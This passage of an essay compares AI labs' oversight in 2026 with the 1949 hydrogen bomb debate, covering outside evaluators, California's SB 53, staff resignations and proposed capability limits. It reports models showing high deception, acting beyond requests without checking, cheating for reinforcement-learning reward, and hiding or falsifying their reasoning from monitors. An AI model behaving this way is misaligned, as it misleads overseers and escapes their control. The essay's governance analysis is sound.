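White also summarized METR's main finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that the use of AI in research accounted for most of the increase.

The public version of a risk report can also leave a different impression from the private one. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from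 one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2 and the company had reasons to think its estimate was too high. But the wording omitted that the estimate was uncertain and very close to 2. Truman's announcement that work on the hydrogen bomb would "continue" was also accurate but incomplete, because it omitted that there had been a choice. In Anthropic's case, however, an outside organization read the private version within months and could tell the public how the two versions differed.

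In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Without outside reviewers, Anthropic would have been the only judge of whether they had crossed it.

The terms of these arrangements vary. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. METR's employees therefore see the material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic cannot veto the findings. It can require deletions only in categories set beforehand, but it decides which material falls into those categories.

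OpenAI agreed in November to admit four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own results, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month assignment for six people. They will look for signs that models undermine the controls on themselves or their successors during training, in tests and in internal use. OpenAI has agreed that they may publicly explain the limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter assignment of six weeks, which covers OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation.

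Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's pledge of 12 September.

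A more basic objection is that the companies can end these arrangements whenever they like. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but bank examiners' role is established by law. Congress also established the GAC by law, and Truman still rejected its advice. METR's influence depends mainly on its freedom to publish, which the GAC did not have.

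Who pays the evaluator is a related problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic admits that pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has pointed out that evaluators need expertise and consistent methods as well as access. EconoTimes reports that an evaluator who tests only a model may miss what it can do when used with other software.

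### What governments require companies to disclose

Six companies promised to use outside auditors as part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before anyone has settled all the standards they should apply.

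California has gone further than the federal government by making some disclosure compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The strictest rules apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

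The law also requires the largest companies to regularly send the same state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries are confidential, so the public does not see them. A company may also remove trade secrets from what it publishes if it explains the deletions as far as it safely can and keeps the full version for five years.

SB 53 is closer to the GAC's 1949 recommendation than to the Atomic Energy Act, because it separates the existence of a danger from the technical details. But it mainly requires companies to describe their decisions, and it does not give a state official the power to block a training run or a release.

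### Whether objections reach the people who decide

In September 2026, objections from OpenAI's own researchers helped stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model the company had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The researchers raised safety concerns during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model.

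Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained why the company had shelved its newest model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain added that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

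Here the people with safety concerns prevailed, unlike the GAC in 1950. OpenAI also gave its reasons within hours of the first press report, while Truman gave no reasons for rejecting his scientists' advice. But OpenAI's decision covered only one version of one product, and the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The GAC's majority had gone much further, recommending that the country never build a whole class of weapon.

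By November the concerns inside OpenAI and Anthropic had broadened. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

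One technical reason the sources gave is that companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to win the reward. The other is that developers have relied on reading models' written reasoning, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

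OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that its responsibility began in training and included its own use of models. It also said that it might slow down or hold back, even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

These replies did not contradict the employees' main point, that the companies had not yet solved the problem of control. The anonymous accounts are limited evidence, because two dozen sources cannot show how many employees hold each view, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the public heard of the disagreement while the companies were still making the decisions, whereas Senator Johnson's leak in 1949 had left the public unaware of the GAC's opposition.

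Two employees made their objections public by resigning. One was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic and left in September. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the safety work at both companies was real but inadequate, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such powerful systems.

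Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. This estimate is a judgment, not a calculation, but he has access to the company's evidence. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance partly over his advice on the hydrogen bomb, but Hubinger did not lose his position for writing this.

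David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) includes OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Robinson's complaint matters for judging the published reports because he knew how the company wrote them, though outsiders can't easily check one person's view of a culture.

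SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager. The largest companies must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least every three months. This rule directly addresses one of the faults of 1949, because it does not depend on a leader deciding whom to hear.

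The law's protection is narrow, though. Coxon worked on the early training of models, so he may not have qualified, and the law does not cover posting a warning on social media or speaking to a reporter. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would give broader protection to AI employees who report security flaws or dangers to the government, and would stop companies from using contracts to remove it.

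### The proposal for agreed limits on AI

Nobody in high office sponsored the Fermi–Rabi pledge, but in November 2026 OpenAI's leaders publicly proposed limits on what they and their rivals would build. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, suggested that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and go past each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web (November 2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

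A limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. (In practice models predict pieces of words.) A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Better prediction means lower perplexity, so companies could agree not to go below a certain number until they had shown that their safeguards worked.

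Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered Altman and Brockman's proposal on 4 December 2026, four days after they made it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity is easy to manipulate and misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thought a perplexity limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

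The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A company could then stay within the limit while making its models more powerful by a method that also encourages them to cheat. Kaplan's criticism doesn't settle whether another measure or a combination of measures would work better.

The limit would also be harder to verify than a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, because a model's perplexity leaves no trace like the debris of an explosion. To measure it, an outsider would need access to the model and a text that the company had not used in training. Agreed limits on AI would therefore require something like the inspectors that Fermi and Rabi hoped to do without. In a September essay that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise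 to slow down.

The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic gave the proposal a much better hearing than the Fermi–Rabi pledge received. Both companies published figures, and anyone could read the proposal and the objection. But the participants would themselves be bound by the result, and they held the discussion on their own websites, using a measure that one of them had chosen. The discussion was not about stopping altogether, which some of their employees favor. By early December, no company had accepted a limit.

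### Whether a rival's progress settles the matter

Coxon said that his former colleagues see the danger but continue because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. This is close to the Joint Chiefs' argument of 1949. Both groups assumed that their own restraint would not prevent the technology from being developed, and that it would be worse for someone else to develop it first. Coxon left because he no longer accepted this reasoning, while Hubinger agreed with his description of the danger but stayed.

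AI companies can test the first assumption better than Truman's advisers could, since the advisers had no direct evidence of Soviet work on fusion. The companies can use each other's released models and hire each other's researchers, and Coxon had worked for both. The companies know less about each other's unreleased models, which matter most for the race.

Events in 2026 show that restraint can also spread between rivals. In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had "critical" cyberattack abilities. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios reported that month that Anthropic at first insisted that its safeguards were good enough and that it did not need to slow down.

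By September both Amodei and Altman had joined calls for a slower pace, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman then promised the same for OpenAI. Oppenheimer had hoped that the Soviet Union would imitate American restraint, and something similar has happened among AI companies, although OpenAI's promise turned out weaker than Anthropic's.

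However, neither company has been willing to leave the race on its own. Admitting evaluators or canceling a release is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a place among the leaders, so these examples show only that competition does not determine every decision, not that it has lost its influence.

A law that applied to every company would answer part of the competitive argument, because no company would fall behind its American rivals by obeying it. Amodei has proposed five principles for such a law. White told Byrne's committee that one is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, so that people stay involved in the work. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that American lawmakers were also working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August.

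*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three further proposals in Congress. All three would create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models, though Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

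Any of these would move some of the power to decide from executives to officials. They would not bind companies in other countries, so the argument about a rival would remain, but it would again be about rival governments. None of the three was law on 4 December 2026, and most of the measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start.
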